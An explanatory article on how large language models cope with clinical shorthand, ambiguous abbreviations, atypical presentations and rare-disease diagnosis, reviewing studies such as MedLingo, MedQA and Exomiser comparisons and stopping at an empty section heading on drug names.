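# How language models handle rare and ambiguous clinical terms and atypical presentations

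## Clinical terms, typical cases and how models are tested

Large language models generate text by predicting how a passage continues. Researchers have tested them heavily on medicine, and the strongest models of 2026 pick the right answer to about 19 in 20 questions from the US medical licensing exam. In hospital records, though, doctors write in shorthand, some abbreviations have several meanings, and some patients with a common disease lack its usual signs. Models can make mistakes with each of these, and an exam score gives little information about how often they do.

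*Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) compares a hospital note about a 27-year-old man with chest pain to the opening of an exam vignette, the short written case that an exam question is based on. The vignette begins with a full sentence saying that he presents to urgent care complaining of chest pain. The note begins "27 yo M p/w CP" and continues in fragments through the physical examination. The right-hand column below shows those fragments written out in the style of an exam.

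| Part of the visit | Hospital note | The same content in exam prose |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 27 yo M p/w CP | A 27-year-old male presents with chest pain |
| General appearance | WD/WN | He is well developed and well nourished |
| Eyes | EOMI, PERRLA | Extraocular movements are intact; the pupils are equal, round and reactive to light and accommodation |
| Abdomen | Soft, NT, BS+ | The abdomen is soft and nontender, with bowel sounds present |
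| Limbs | WWP. No C/C/E | The limbs are warm and well perfused, with no clubbing, cyanosis or edema |

The two columns share almost nothing except "27", "soft" and "no". Clinicians write in this shorthand because they have little time for documentation, as Jia and colleagues point out, and a colleague on the ward understands it fully. She has seen "EOMI" thousands of times, and she reads "BS" as bowel sounds because it follows "Abd". Under a chest heading, she would read it as breath sounds.

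### Tokens and pretraining

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a number. A frequent word like "pain" is normally a single token. An abbreviation like "PERRLA" often breaks into several fragments that have nothing to do with pupils on their own, so the model has to infer the meaning from their combination and the surrounding text.

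The associations that make this possible come from pretraining. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text, the pretraining corpus. At each position, the model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of such steps, "intact" becomes a likely continuation of "extraocular movements" if the corpus contains the phrase often enough. For the model to link "EOMI" to that phrase, the corpus must also contain documents in which the abbreviation and its expansion occur together, or in which the context makes the meaning clear.

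Of the three public corpora that Jia and colleagues examined, C4 holds about 0.15 trillion tokens, RedPajama 1.2 trillion and Dolma 2.3 trillion. They consist largely of text from the open web, while hospital records are confidential, so most models learn medicine from research articles, health sites, encyclopedias and patient forums. (A few specialized models get further training on hospital notes.) As a result, a term that is common in hospital notes can be rare in the training text, and a less common one can appear there often. In the discharge notes of MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified hospital records, Jia and colleagues counted "EOMI", a routine eye finding, 179,351 times, but they estimated that only 875 documents in Dolma use it in its clinical sense. "GBM", short for glioblastoma, an uncommon brain cancer, occurs 1,824 times in the notes and in an estimated 204,479 Dolma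 documents. The MIMIC-IV figures count occurrences and the Dolma figures count documents, so the ratios between them mean little, but the order of the two terms is clearly reversed.

### Three separate difficulties

People call many things in a medical record "unusual", which groups together problems with different causes. A distinction from older work on extracting data from records helps to separate them. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (Patterson, South and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the term, a string of characters on the page, from the concept it stands for. For example, "LVEF", "lv ej frac" and "ejection fraction" are separate terms for one concept, a measure of how well the heart pumps.

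A rare term is one that seldom appears in a model's training text, even if doctors use it often. "EOMI" is rare in this sense, although it appears in the record of almost any thorough physical examination.

An ambiguous term maps to more than one concept. "PE" can mean pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), pulmonary edema, peripheral edema, physical examination or even physical education. Ambiguous terms need not be rare, and short abbreviations are often both common and ambiguous. A common abbreviation can also have a rare meaning. Patterson and colleagues give the example of "CCS", which frequently stands for cubic centimeters but in fewer than 0.1% of mentions refers to a Canadian Cardiovascular Society score for the severity of heart disease.

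*Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation* (Shikino et al., 2024) uses a definition in which a patient's presentation is atypical if it has a shortage of prototypical features. Those are the features that doctors see most often in patients with the disease, that appear when it is advanced, or that textbooks list. A presentation can also be atypical because a feature has an unexpected value.

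We can tell these problems apart by asking whether rewriting the note in full words would remove them. It would remove a rare abbreviation, and also an ambiguous one if the writer knows what was meant. A heart attack without chest pain would still be an atypical presentation.

An atypical presentation is also different from a rare disease. In each row of the grid below, the disease stays the same and only the presentation changes. Wilson disease, in the lower row, is an inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the body.

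| | Typical presentation | Atypical presentation |
|---|---|---|
| **Common disease** | Heart attack with crushing chest pain that spreads to the left arm | Heart attack with nausea and exhaustion but no chest pain |
| **Rare disease** | Wilson disease with liver damage, tremor and brownish rings around the corneas | Wilson disease that first appears as depression, with no obvious liver trouble |

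Missing either disease is dangerous in both columns. An untreated heart attack can kill within hours. Wilson disease usually leaves more time, but without treatment it does permanent damage and is eventually fatal. The danger depends on the disease and how quickly treatment has to start, not on how rare the disease is or how unusually it presents. The 25 real cases that Shikino and colleagues collected all belong in the top right cell, but the harm from missing them varies enormously. They include an acute aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery), an ectopic pregnancy, an appendicitis, a caffeine intoxication and a generalized anxiety disorder. A missed dissection may kill the patient the same day, while a missed anxiety disorder prolongs the patient's distress.

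The top right cell, common diseases that present atypically, probably deserves more attention than it gets because of the number of patients in it. Suppose a common disease affects 1,000 people a year in some region and a tenth of them present atypically. That makes 100 patients, five times as many as a rare disease that affects 20 people a year. These figures are invented, but their order of magnitude is plausible. Shikino and colleagues cite evidence that atypical presentations make up a substantial portion of outpatient consultations and carry a higher risk of diagnostic error.

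### When one patient poses all three

A doctor might write "78 yo F c/o malaise x2d. No CP. AVSS." about a 78-year-old woman who is having a heart attack without pain. "AVSS" means "afebrile, vital signs stable", and Jia and colleagues estimate that only 12 documents in Dolma use it that way. "CP" is ambiguous because it can mean chest pain or cerebral palsy. A heart attack without pain is an atypical presentation, and the only symptom she reports, malaise, fits many conditions.

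Vague and rare terms may be more common in notes on atypical cases. Doctors have standard phrases for classic presentations, but for an atypical one they may fall back on something vague ("not himself", "generally unwell") or use an uncommon word for an uncommon finding. If so, models would tend to have the most trouble interpreting notes about the patients who are hardest to diagnose.

This hypothesis could easily be wrong. Shorthand exists mainly for routine findings, which is why the normal eye examination has an abbreviation. A puzzled doctor might write longer, plainer sentences than usual, so the notes of atypical patients would contain fewer rare terms. Vague wording also appears in typical cases. Patterson and colleagues note that chest radiograph reports rarely state a diagnosis of pneumonia outright, and that a system looking for pneumonia may have to rely on words like "opacity"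 and "consolidation".

A simple test would be to take the notes of patients who turned out to have the same disease, count the rare and ambiguous terms in the typical and atypical cases, and then have clinicians rewrite every note in full words. If a model's accuracy rose more on the atypical cases than on the typical ones, wording would account for part of the gap between them. If it rose equally on both, the difficulty with clinical terms would be separate from the difficulty with atypical presentations.

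### The usual test

Most claims about the medical ability of language models rest on simple multiple-choice tests. The best-known benchmark, MedQA, consists of questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Each question describes a patient in a paragraph, asks for the diagnosis or the right way to manage the case, and offers four answers. The test portion of the English version has 1,273 questions. The model returns a letter for each question, a script compares it with the answer key, and the score is the proportion of correct answers.

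By that measure current models are very good. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 configurations of general-purpose language models in October 2026. Their scores ranged from 78.32% to 96.86%, and GPT-6.1 Sol at a low reasoning setting scored highest. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models in September 2026. The best scored 94.7%, compared with 87% for human experts. The weakest, the two-year-old Llama 3.1 8B, scored 67.5%, above the 60% a human candidate needs to pass.

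Much of this accuracy depends on the multiple-choice format, however. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve of the models the same questions without the answer choices and had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judge whether each free-text answer matched the key. Over 2,576 questions from MedQA and two similar sets, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost at least about 24 points, and the two models with special medical training lost the most, 37.6 and 40.0 points. Some of the drop is probably an artifact, because a question written for four choices can have more than one defensible answer without them, and the judge credited only the one in the key. But this is unlikely to explain a fall of 31 points, and the judge seems reliable, since an independent expert agreed with 49 of 50 verdicts. The answer choices matter for rare terms and atypical cases because they give the correct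 diagnosis in its standard spelling, so the model never has to get from a vague complaint to the name of a disease unaided.

Another concern is that models may have seen MedQA's questions during pretraining, because the test is public. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer choices and asked it to reconstruct the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions. On average, the models scored 7.4 points higher in multiple choice on questions they could reconstruct than on the rest, but easy questions may be easier both to answer and to reconstruct. Familiarity with the test may inflate the scores somewhat, but it doesn't explain them, because every model got most of its correct answers on questions it could not reconstruct.

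Other omissions come from the way exam questions are written. Freyer and colleagues acknowledge that in MedQA the supplied information is assumed to be enough to choose an answer, whereas a real record may not contain enough to decide. The questions are also written in clean prose, so a model can score above 95% without having to interpret a line like "Abd: Soft, NT, BS+". GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.86% and got 40 questions wrong, but the percentage doesn't show whether those 40 have a rare term or an atypical patient in common, or how many of the errors would have hurt someone. An average can stay high while a model does badly on a small, dangerous group of cases.

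Models score lower on benchmarks that are closer to practice. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and found that leading models scored 84% to 90% on exam-style tests and 45% to 69% on practice-based ones. This doesn't show that messy language causes the gap, because the practice-based tests also set different tasks and score them differently. The review's search ended in August 2025, several model generations ago. *Beyond MedQA* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies medical tests by the clinical background a model receives and the question it has to answer, and difficulty grows as either comes closer to real care. Most comparisons between exams and practice change both at once. BRIDGE is a benchmark built from health records, case reports and consultations, and its developers attribute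 the drop in scores to the models' weaker grasp of the language of health care, as Medical Economics (2026) reported. They may well be right, but to show it they would need to test the same cases in exam wording and clinical wording.

Few studies of language models in medicine have used real patient records. Jia and colleagues cite a systematic review of more than 500 studies, only 5% of which used real patient-care data. Stanford Medicine's *clinical ai has boomed* (2026) describes the same review and reports that nearly half of the studies relied on exam-style questions and very few measured whether models recognized uncertainty. That review covered work up to February 2024. A larger count by Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, covers 4,609 studies up to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (about 23%) used real-world patient data, including 19 prospective randomized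 trials. The share using real data may have grown, but the 5% and 23% figures cannot be compared directly because the two teams sorted studies in different ways, and Chen and colleagues used a language model to help with the sorting.

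## Rare terms and rare diagnoses

A term's exposure is how often it appears together with its meaning in a model's pretraining corpus. Several teams have found that exposure predicts which facts a model recalls. The same should be true of diagnoses, since a model trained on few descriptions of a disease has had little chance to learn which signs go with its name.

### Why exposure predicts recall

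Exposure varies enormously between terms because word use does. The linguist George Zipf ranked words by how often they occur and found that frequency falls roughly in inverse proportion to rank:

f(r) ≈ C / r

Here r is a word's rank and C is the frequency of the most common word. If the most common medical term occurs a million times, the thousandth most common occurs about a thousand times and the hundred-thousandth about ten times. *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers* (Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2025) found a similar pattern in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard list of nearly 19,000 signs and symptoms. Each HPO term has a seven-digit identifier; ataxia (unsteady movement), for example, is HP:0001251. Curators use the terms to describe diseases. A few terms appear in a great many of these descriptions, while 40.4% appear in none.

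Language models learn less about terms that appear less often in their pretraining data. Training a model on one pass through Dolma's 2.3 trillion tokens, in batches of 4 million, would take about 575,000 steps, one per batch. Based on Jia and colleagues' estimates, "GBM" meaning glioblastoma would appear in about one batch in three, and "EOMI" in about one in 660. They estimate that only one document in Dolma reveals what "HKS" means, so the link between the abbreviation and its meaning would influence only one training step.

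*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews how language models handle rare facts like this one. During training, a fact adjusts the model, on average, in proportion to its share of the corpus, and later adjustments for more common material can overwrite it. The training objective also rewards probable text, whether or not it is true. A model that has rarely seen "HKS" can lower its average error by favoring words that often follow hospital abbreviations. The likely result is a fluent but wrong expansion instead of a statement that the meaning is unknown. Even if the model gives the correct expansion some probability, it may never appear, because many systems discard the least probable tokens before choosing the next one.

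Another plausible cause is that the tokenizer breaks rare words into fragments, but the evidence for clinical terms is indirect. Badhe and colleagues rely on general studies of tokenization. Rarity and fragmentation are also hard to separate, because a tokenizer splits words that were rare in the text used to build it. A direct test would compare terms that are equally common in the model's training data but break into different numbers of tokens.

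Hier and colleagues came closest to such a test when they asked models for the identifiers of HPO terms. Longer terms usually break into more tokens, but length was only weakly and inconsistently related to success. The models did much better on identifiers that begin with three zeros, and the team suggests that tokenizers may split these into more predictable pieces. But low numbers also tend to belong to older HPO entries, which have had longer to appear in print. The effect was negligible in the Gene Ontology, a list of terms for genes and cells that also uses seven-digit identifiers, so how tokenizers split digits can't be the whole explanation.

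### The trivia experiments

The best evidence that exposure causes recall comes from trivia questions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran software over 2.1 terabytes of training text to tag every person, place and thing in it. For a question such as where the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They compared these counts with the accuracy of models trained on the same text. BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), answered about 25% of questions correctly when roughly 10 documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55% when 10,000 did.

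Accuracy depended more on how many documents contained both names than on how many contained either one. For questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents containing only one of the names no longer predicted accuracy. If the same is true of clinical terms, frequent use of "HKS" in a corpus would help a model little unless some of the documents also made its meaning clear.

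Kandpal and colleagues tested in two ways whether models do worse on rare facts simply because the questions are harder. People given the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The team also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on all of the C4 corpus and once without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents sharply reduced accuracy on questions that had many of them. Accuracy barely changed on questions that had few, because the first model already got most of those wrong. The second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which may account for a little of the drop, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the documents themselves matter.

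Larger models recalled more rare facts, but recall improved slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for BLOOM and estimated that a model would need 10^18 parameters to match people on questions about rare facts, more than five million times as many as the largest BLOOM. Their introduction gives the figure as 10^15. The forecast assumes that only size changes, but developers have since also changed the training text and methods, so it is of little use for judging the models of 2026.

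Their comparison of corpora has held up better. Largely the same facts were rare in five separately assembled collections of text, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Adding another large sample of the web would therefore do little to improve coverage of facts the web seldom mentions, including the meanings of much hospital shorthand.

### Hospital abbreviations in public text

Jia and colleagues tested whether exposure also predicts the recall of clinical abbreviations. From 3,317 discharge notes in MIMIC-IV, they chose 100 abbreviations and other jargon terms, some common in the notes and some less so. They drafted a question about each with help from OpenAI's o1, then revised the questions by hand. The resulting test, MedLingo, gives very little context because context can reveal the answer. In CASI, an older test set, a note might mention an "enterocutaneous fistula" and then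 an "EC fistula". The team gave each model one worked example and asked it to write out the meaning of each term, with no answer choices. Three language models judged the answers, and people settled the 4.6% on which the judges disagreed.

Measuring exposure took some care. "CA" can mean cancer or California, and a page that contains both "CA" and "cancer" may just give the address of a clinic in Los Angeles. The team counted the documents that contained both an abbreviation and its expansion, drew a sample of up to 500, and had GPT-4o judge how many used the abbreviation in the intended sense. They then scaled the count:

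estimated exposure = (relevant documents in sample ÷ documents in sample) × documents containing both

For example, if 10,000 documents contained both "CA" and "cancer", and 200 of the 500 in the sample used "CA" for cancer, the estimate would be 4,000. This method misses documents that make the meaning clear without spelling it out. For MedLingo, the team therefore also made an estimate from all documents that contained the abbreviation, with or without the expansion, and kept the larger one. The second method doesn't work for short abbreviations with many everyday uses, because a sample of 500 often contains no clinical use of them.

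The main correlations come from CASI, where each of 147 abbreviation-meaning pairs has enough test notes for its own accuracy score. Across four models and three corpora, the rank correlation between exposure and accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With raw counts, before the check for relevance, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.66. MedLingo showed a similar association.

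A model's accuracy did not correlate better with counts from its own training corpus than with counts from the others. LLaMA 7B was trained on RedPajama, but its accuracy correlated at 0.64 with the Dolma counts and 0.56 with the RedPajama counts. This is probably because the corpora share much of the same web text and the RedPajama estimates were rougher. Still, web frequency could partly reflect something else, such as how easy an abbreviation is to guess.

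Comparing models before and after additional medical training gives better evidence of cause. MeLLaMA 13B is LLaMA 2 13B with further training on biomedical papers and MIMIC hospital notes. It scored 84% on MedLingo, against 61% for the original, and did well on terms that are common in notes but rare online. MedLingo also comes from MIMIC, so MeLLaMA may have trained on the notes behind the questions. Its score is therefore a poor guide to other hospitals, but it supports the idea that the original model lacked exposure to these terms. Training on biomedical text without hospital notes had mixed effects. Meditron 70B scored 81% against 73% for its base model, while OpenBioLLM 70B scored 80% against 83% for its own.

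The mismatch between public text and hospital notes extends well beyond "EOMI" and "GBM". Across the 100 MedLingo terms, the correlation between frequency in Dolma and frequency in MIMIC-IV was only 0.15, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

| Abbreviation | Meaning | Dolma, estimated documents | MIMIC-IV notes, occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| HKS | Heel-knee-shin test | 1 | 6,457 |
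| GynHx | Gynecological history | 8 | 2,452 |
| ppx | Prophylaxis (preventive treatment) | 594 | 20,231 |
| BK | Below knee | 1,251 | 3,661 |
| PRN | As needed | 91,284 | 1,043,282 |
| AFIB | Atrial fibrillation | 111,475 | 82,950 |

The sources of useful documents also vary by term. For the median MedLingo term, research papers supplied 33% of the useful documents. But medical encyclopedias and dictionaries supplied 47% for "EOMI", and patient forums supplied 61% for "Abx" (antibiotics). A developer who removed patient forums as low-quality text would remove most of the documents that explain "Abx".

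Models can also learn falsehoods from the documents they are exposed to. Jia and colleagues tested 12 disputed or debunked medical claims, such as the idea that chelation (a treatment that removes metals from the body) cures cancer. Four general models supported the claims in 10% of answers when asked whether there was any evidence for them, and in 31% when asked how the supposed effect worked. The share of documents in favor of a claim seemed to predict these errors better than the number of documents, but the relationship was weak and 12 claims are too few to establish it.

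### How far stronger models close the gap

The MedLingo scores rise steeply from the older open models to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Released | MedLingo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | February 2023 | 54% |
| LLaMA 13B | February 2023 | 55% |
| LLaMA 33B | February 2023 | 66% |
| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 71% |
| LLaMA 3.1 Instruct 8B | July 2024 | 64% |
| LLaMA 3.3 Instruct 70B | December 2024 | 83% |
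| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 96% |

The four LLaMA models of 2023 trained on the same corpus, so the rise from 54% to 71% suggests that a larger model can learn more from the same few documents. In some CASI notes, "PAC" stands for "post anesthesia care", and an estimated 25 documents pair the abbreviation with that meaning. LLaMA 7B got this meaning right 60% of the time and LLaMA 65B 89%.

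Frequency doesn't explain every case, though. An estimated 844 documents pair "AMA" with "advanced maternal age", but LLaMA 7B and 13B never gave that meaning, while the 65B model gave it 94% of the time. "AMA" also stands for "against medical advice" and the American Medical Association, so the smaller models may have favored a better-known meaning.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet got four questions wrong, compared with 46 for LLaMA 7B. It was also the only model tested that could expand "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable). On this test, most of the gap had closed by late 2024. Current models probably do at least as well, but that is an extrapolation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 96 out of 100 is consistent with a true accuracy of about 90% to 98%. The model was also one of the three judges, but any leniency would have affected the result only if the other two shared it. Its developer, Anthropic, doesn't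 publish its training corpus, so outsiders can't tell whether it saw these terms more often in training or made better use of the examples it saw.

MedLingo may also be easier than the hardest real notes. All of its terms come from one hospital, and the researchers had to be able to work out each meaning from the notes. Shorthand used by a single department could be rarer. Even 96% accuracy could leave mistakes in many notes. If a note had 20 abbreviations as hard as those in MedLingo, and errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.96^20, or about 56%. The chance should be much lower in real notes, because most of their abbreviations are common.

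### Recalling an identifier

Recalling an identifier like HP:0001251 is a purer test of memory than interpreting an abbreviation, which offers some clues to its meaning. Hier and colleagues gave two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, each of 18,988 HPO terms and asked for the matching identifier. GPT-4o got 8.8% right and Llama 9.3%. Accuracy was only 0.3% on the roughly 7,700 terms that nobody had used to describe a disease. These figures imply an accuracy of about 15% on the remaining terms.

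GPT-4o's 8.8% score doesn't show how many of the terms it understands. HPO terms appear an average of 30,903 times in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, while their identifiers appear an average of 1.1 times. A model can therefore have plenty of text to learn what ataxia is but almost none to learn its identifier. Most neurologists also know what ataxia is without knowing its identifier. A fair test of understanding would require the model to define a term or name the one that fits a description of a patient.

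Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024), in *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, point out that GPT-4 can define a rare term accurately and still invent its identifier. In their test, GPT-4 gave the right identifier for 8% of 18,800 HPO terms. Accuracy correlated at 0.33 with the frequency of the identifier and only 0.03 with the frequency of the term.

They also asked GPT-4 to convert protein names into gene symbols, and it got 95% right. Each symbol appears an average of 11,366 times in the archive, and the symbols' designers made them easy to remember ("NEFL" stands for neurofilament light chain). For these symbols, frequency made no measurable difference to accuracy. Even the least common ones, which still averaged more than 100 appearances, had accuracy above 80%. Extra exposure seems to matter a great deal when a pairing is almost absent from the literature, but very little once it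 is well established.

A wrong identifier can still do harm if another program reads it, because one wrong digit may make it refer to a different symptom. Software can avoid this by looking up the identifier instead of having the model generate it.

### When the answer is a rare disease

Some programs for diagnosing rare diseases take HPO terms as input. Exomiser, one of the most widely used, can also analyze a patient's DNA, but its phenotype-only mode uses just the patient's signs and symptoms (the phenotype). Exomiser stores a profile for each of thousands of diseases, listing the HPO terms that clinicians have reported in patients with that disease. It compares the patient's terms with each profile and ranks the diseases by how well they match.

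Two terms can match without being identical, because the ontology arranges them in a hierarchy. If the patient has a hand tremor and the profile lists a leg tremor, both fall under tremor, so they count as a partial match. Programs of this kind also give more weight to unusual findings. A standard measure is information content:

IC(t) = −log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the share of diseases that have the term t. A sign found in one disease in four has an information content of 2 bits, and a sign found in one disease in 1,024 has 10 bits. Two diseases that share the second sign have much more in common than two that share the first.

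This design avoids much of the exposure problem because a disease with three published papers has a profile, possibly a less detailed one, just as a disease with 3,000 does. A language model has no such profiles, so its associations for the first disease depend on three papers that may not be in its training data.

Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) found that large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy of traditional decision support tools. They compared seven language models with one such tool, Exomiser, on 5,213 published cases covering 378 genetic diseases. Exomiser received each case as HPO terms. The language models received the same information as text, with the patient's sex and ages followed by lists of the signs that were present or absent. The table gives top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis was among the first k suggestions.

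| System | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser, phenotype only | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B, trained for medicine | 19% | 28% | 31% |

o1-preview was the best of the seven language models. Exomiser's lead over it grew from 12 points at top-1 to 22 at top-10, which means that the model often left the correct disease off its list altogether. Exomiser also led whether a case came with few recorded signs or many.

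Earlier studies gave very mixed results, partly because people disagree about what counts as a correct answer. In one set of 80 difficult cases, two scorers agreed on only 66%. Reese and colleagues avoided this problem by using software to match every answer to a disease ontology. They gave credit for naming a disease without its genetic subtype because neither Exomiser nor the models had any genetic data.

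The comparison may still not have been fair. The team includes developers of Exomiser, and experts had already coded the cases in the form Exomiser needs. Exomiser's disease profiles come from the medical literature, so some may draw on the same case reports used in the test, though the language models may have trained on those reports too. The models received only lists of signs, without the order of events and the detail that a doctor's account would contain.

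Rarity alone probably doesn't explain the models' low scores. Reese and colleagues cite an earlier study in which language models diagnosed 63 genetic conditions from textbook-like descriptions, each with two to five characteristic signs. Their top-10 accuracy was 81% to 89%, compared with 36.8% for o1-preview on the published cases. The 63 conditions may have been better known than those in the published cases, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that models can often name a rare disease from its classic features and have more trouble diagnosing real patients.

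### Newer models on the same cases

A newer specialized model appears to do much better on the same 5,213 cases. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained RaDaR, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones. RaDaR listed the correct diagnosis among its first five suggestions in 48.17% of the 5,213 cases. The top-5 score for o1-preview must lie between its top-3 score of 31.2% and its top-10 score of 36.8%.

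Chen and colleagues also report that RaDaR beat the phenotype-matching programs they tested, including Exomiser. This is harder to accept because Exomiser's top-5 accuracy in the results of Reese and colleagues must be between 46.3% and 58.5%, and 48.17% is near the bottom of that range. The two teams may have scored answers differently or run Exomiser with different settings. RaDaR's training cases and the test cases also both came from published reports, so some patients could be in both sets. On RareBench, a separate set of 1,196 cases, the general-purpose model gpt-oss scored 55.02% and RaDaR 53.93%, both ahead of the phenotype-matching programs.

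RaDaR's results at three Chinese hospitals show how much a model loses when it has only a list of signs.

| Hospital | Full clinical record | HPO-style signs only |
|---|---|---|
| Peking Union Medical College Hospital | 66.92% | 35.07% |
| Xuanwu Hospital | 72.57% | 28.57% |
| Xijing Hospital | 84.07% | 55.56% |

Part of this loss came from inaccurate coding of the signs and part from details that the codes left out. The better approach may therefore depend on who prepares the case. Exomiser does well when an expert has coded the signs carefully, while a language model can read the uncoded note. RaDaR was developed for full text, so other models might lose less when given codes instead.

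Phenotype-matching programs still outperformed a newer general-purpose model in a July 2026 comparison. In *GraphRareBench*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 237 cases with two to four signs each and asked it to rank a fixed list of candidate diseases, usually about 69. They scored each system by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a case 1 point if the correct disease is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, then averages over all cases. Random ranking scored 0.070, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.247, Exomiser 0.322, and LIRICAL, another phenotype-matching program, 0.502.

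However, Guo and colleagues generated these cases from disease profiles, not real patients, and replaced nearly every sign with a vaguer one from the level above in the HPO. Exomiser and LIRICAL use profiles of the same kind, which gives them an advantage. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose to 0.313 when it received the original signs. Neither this comparison nor the ones on the 5,213 cases included the strongest general-purpose models of 2026, so it is unclear whether those models would match Exomiser.

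### Patients whom doctors could not diagnose

Published case reports can make a disease look easier to recognize than it was, because the people who write them already know the diagnosis. *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network* (Shyr, Cassini and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the records of 90 patients whom other doctors had referred to a US program for unsolved cases. All 90 eventually received a diagnosis, after a median of 7.6 years. Each model read the summary prepared when the patient entered the program and listed possible diseases. Physicians scored the lists without knowing which model had written each one.

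The August 2024 version of GPT-4o included the exact diagnosis in 13.3% of cases, and Llama 3.1 8B in 10.0%. The program's physicians had made the diagnosis by clinical review in 5.6%. GPT-4o's figure rises to 23.3% if answers with the right disease but the wrong genetic subtype also count.

These percentages correspond to 12, 9 and 5 of the 90 patients. Shyr and colleagues found GPT-4o's advantage over clinical review statistically significant, but their test treated the 5.6% as a fixed benchmark, as if a different group of patients would have given the same rate. The models could also list many diseases, and their training ran to a later date than most of the physicians' reviews, when some of the diseases may have been better known. Even so, a list that costs three cents and takes five seconds would be useful if it contained the right answer for one patient in eight, though doctors would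 still have to find that answer among the wrong ones.

### The same diseases in ten languages

*Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Meditron3-70B were about as accurate in other languages as in English, which suggests that they don't depend on exposure in the language of the question. The study used 4,917 published cases and expert translations of the HPO terms. GPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first in 19.9% of cases in English, and its accuracy in the nine other languages ranged from 16.9% in Japanese to 20.6% in Dutch. In Czech it was 18.0%, although only 1.0% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, are in Czech, compared with 5.4% in German and about 43% in English. Meditron3-70B was similarly consistent, and English was its worst language for including the correct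 diagnosis in its top ten.

A simple count of matching documents in each language would not predict this. Chimirri and colleagues conclude that the models can apply knowledge learned mostly from English text to questions in other languages. But the result doesn't show that exposure is unimportant, because the diseases were the same in every language, and one that is rare in the literature was equally rare for the model whether the question was in Dutch or Japanese. Testing whether exposure matters would require comparing diseases, to see whether accuracy falls when fewer documents link a disease to its signs.

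The test also made it fairly easy for models to transfer knowledge between languages. The prompts used standard medical terms, without the shorthand found in local notes, and asked for the diagnosis in English. In a smaller check with 100 cases in Italian, German and Spanish, answering in the local language made no consistent difference. But all ten languages have a large presence online. Badhe and colleagues cite research that found severe drops in performance in Amharic and Sepedi, two African languages with far less text on the web.

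## The same finding in different words

When Chimirri and colleagues tested GPT-4o on rare diseases, it was about as accurate in Czech as in English, but it may have solved different cases in each language. A model can also solve different cases depending on the wording within one language, because doctors and patients often have several terms for the same thing, such as "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" or "acetaminophen" and "Tylenol".

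To test for this, researchers ask a model a question, replace a term with an equivalent one, and ask again. The correct answer stays the same, so if the model's answer changes, at least one of its answers is wrong.

### Accuracy and flip rate

The obvious way to score such a test is to compare the model's accuracy before and after the rewording. Another is to calculate the flip rate, the share of questions on which its answer changed:

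flip rate = questions with a changed answer ÷ all questions

The two can give very different impressions. In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions in both wordings.

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| **Wrong before** | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% with both wordings, but eight answers changed from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right. Suppose the model also changed from one wrong answer to another on 4 of the 12 questions it got wrong both times. The flip rate is then 20%, although accuracy hasn't changed. If each question were a patient, the eight new correct diagnoses would not help the eight patients who lost theirs.

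A fall in accuracy therefore gives only a minimum for the flip rate. If accuracy drops by 4 points, at least 4% of the answers changed, and the true figure could be several times higher.

An answer can flip even when the wording stays the same, because chatbots usually generate text with some randomness. Careful testers therefore either remove the randomness or ask the original question twice to see how often the answer changes without rewording.

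### Brand and generic drug names

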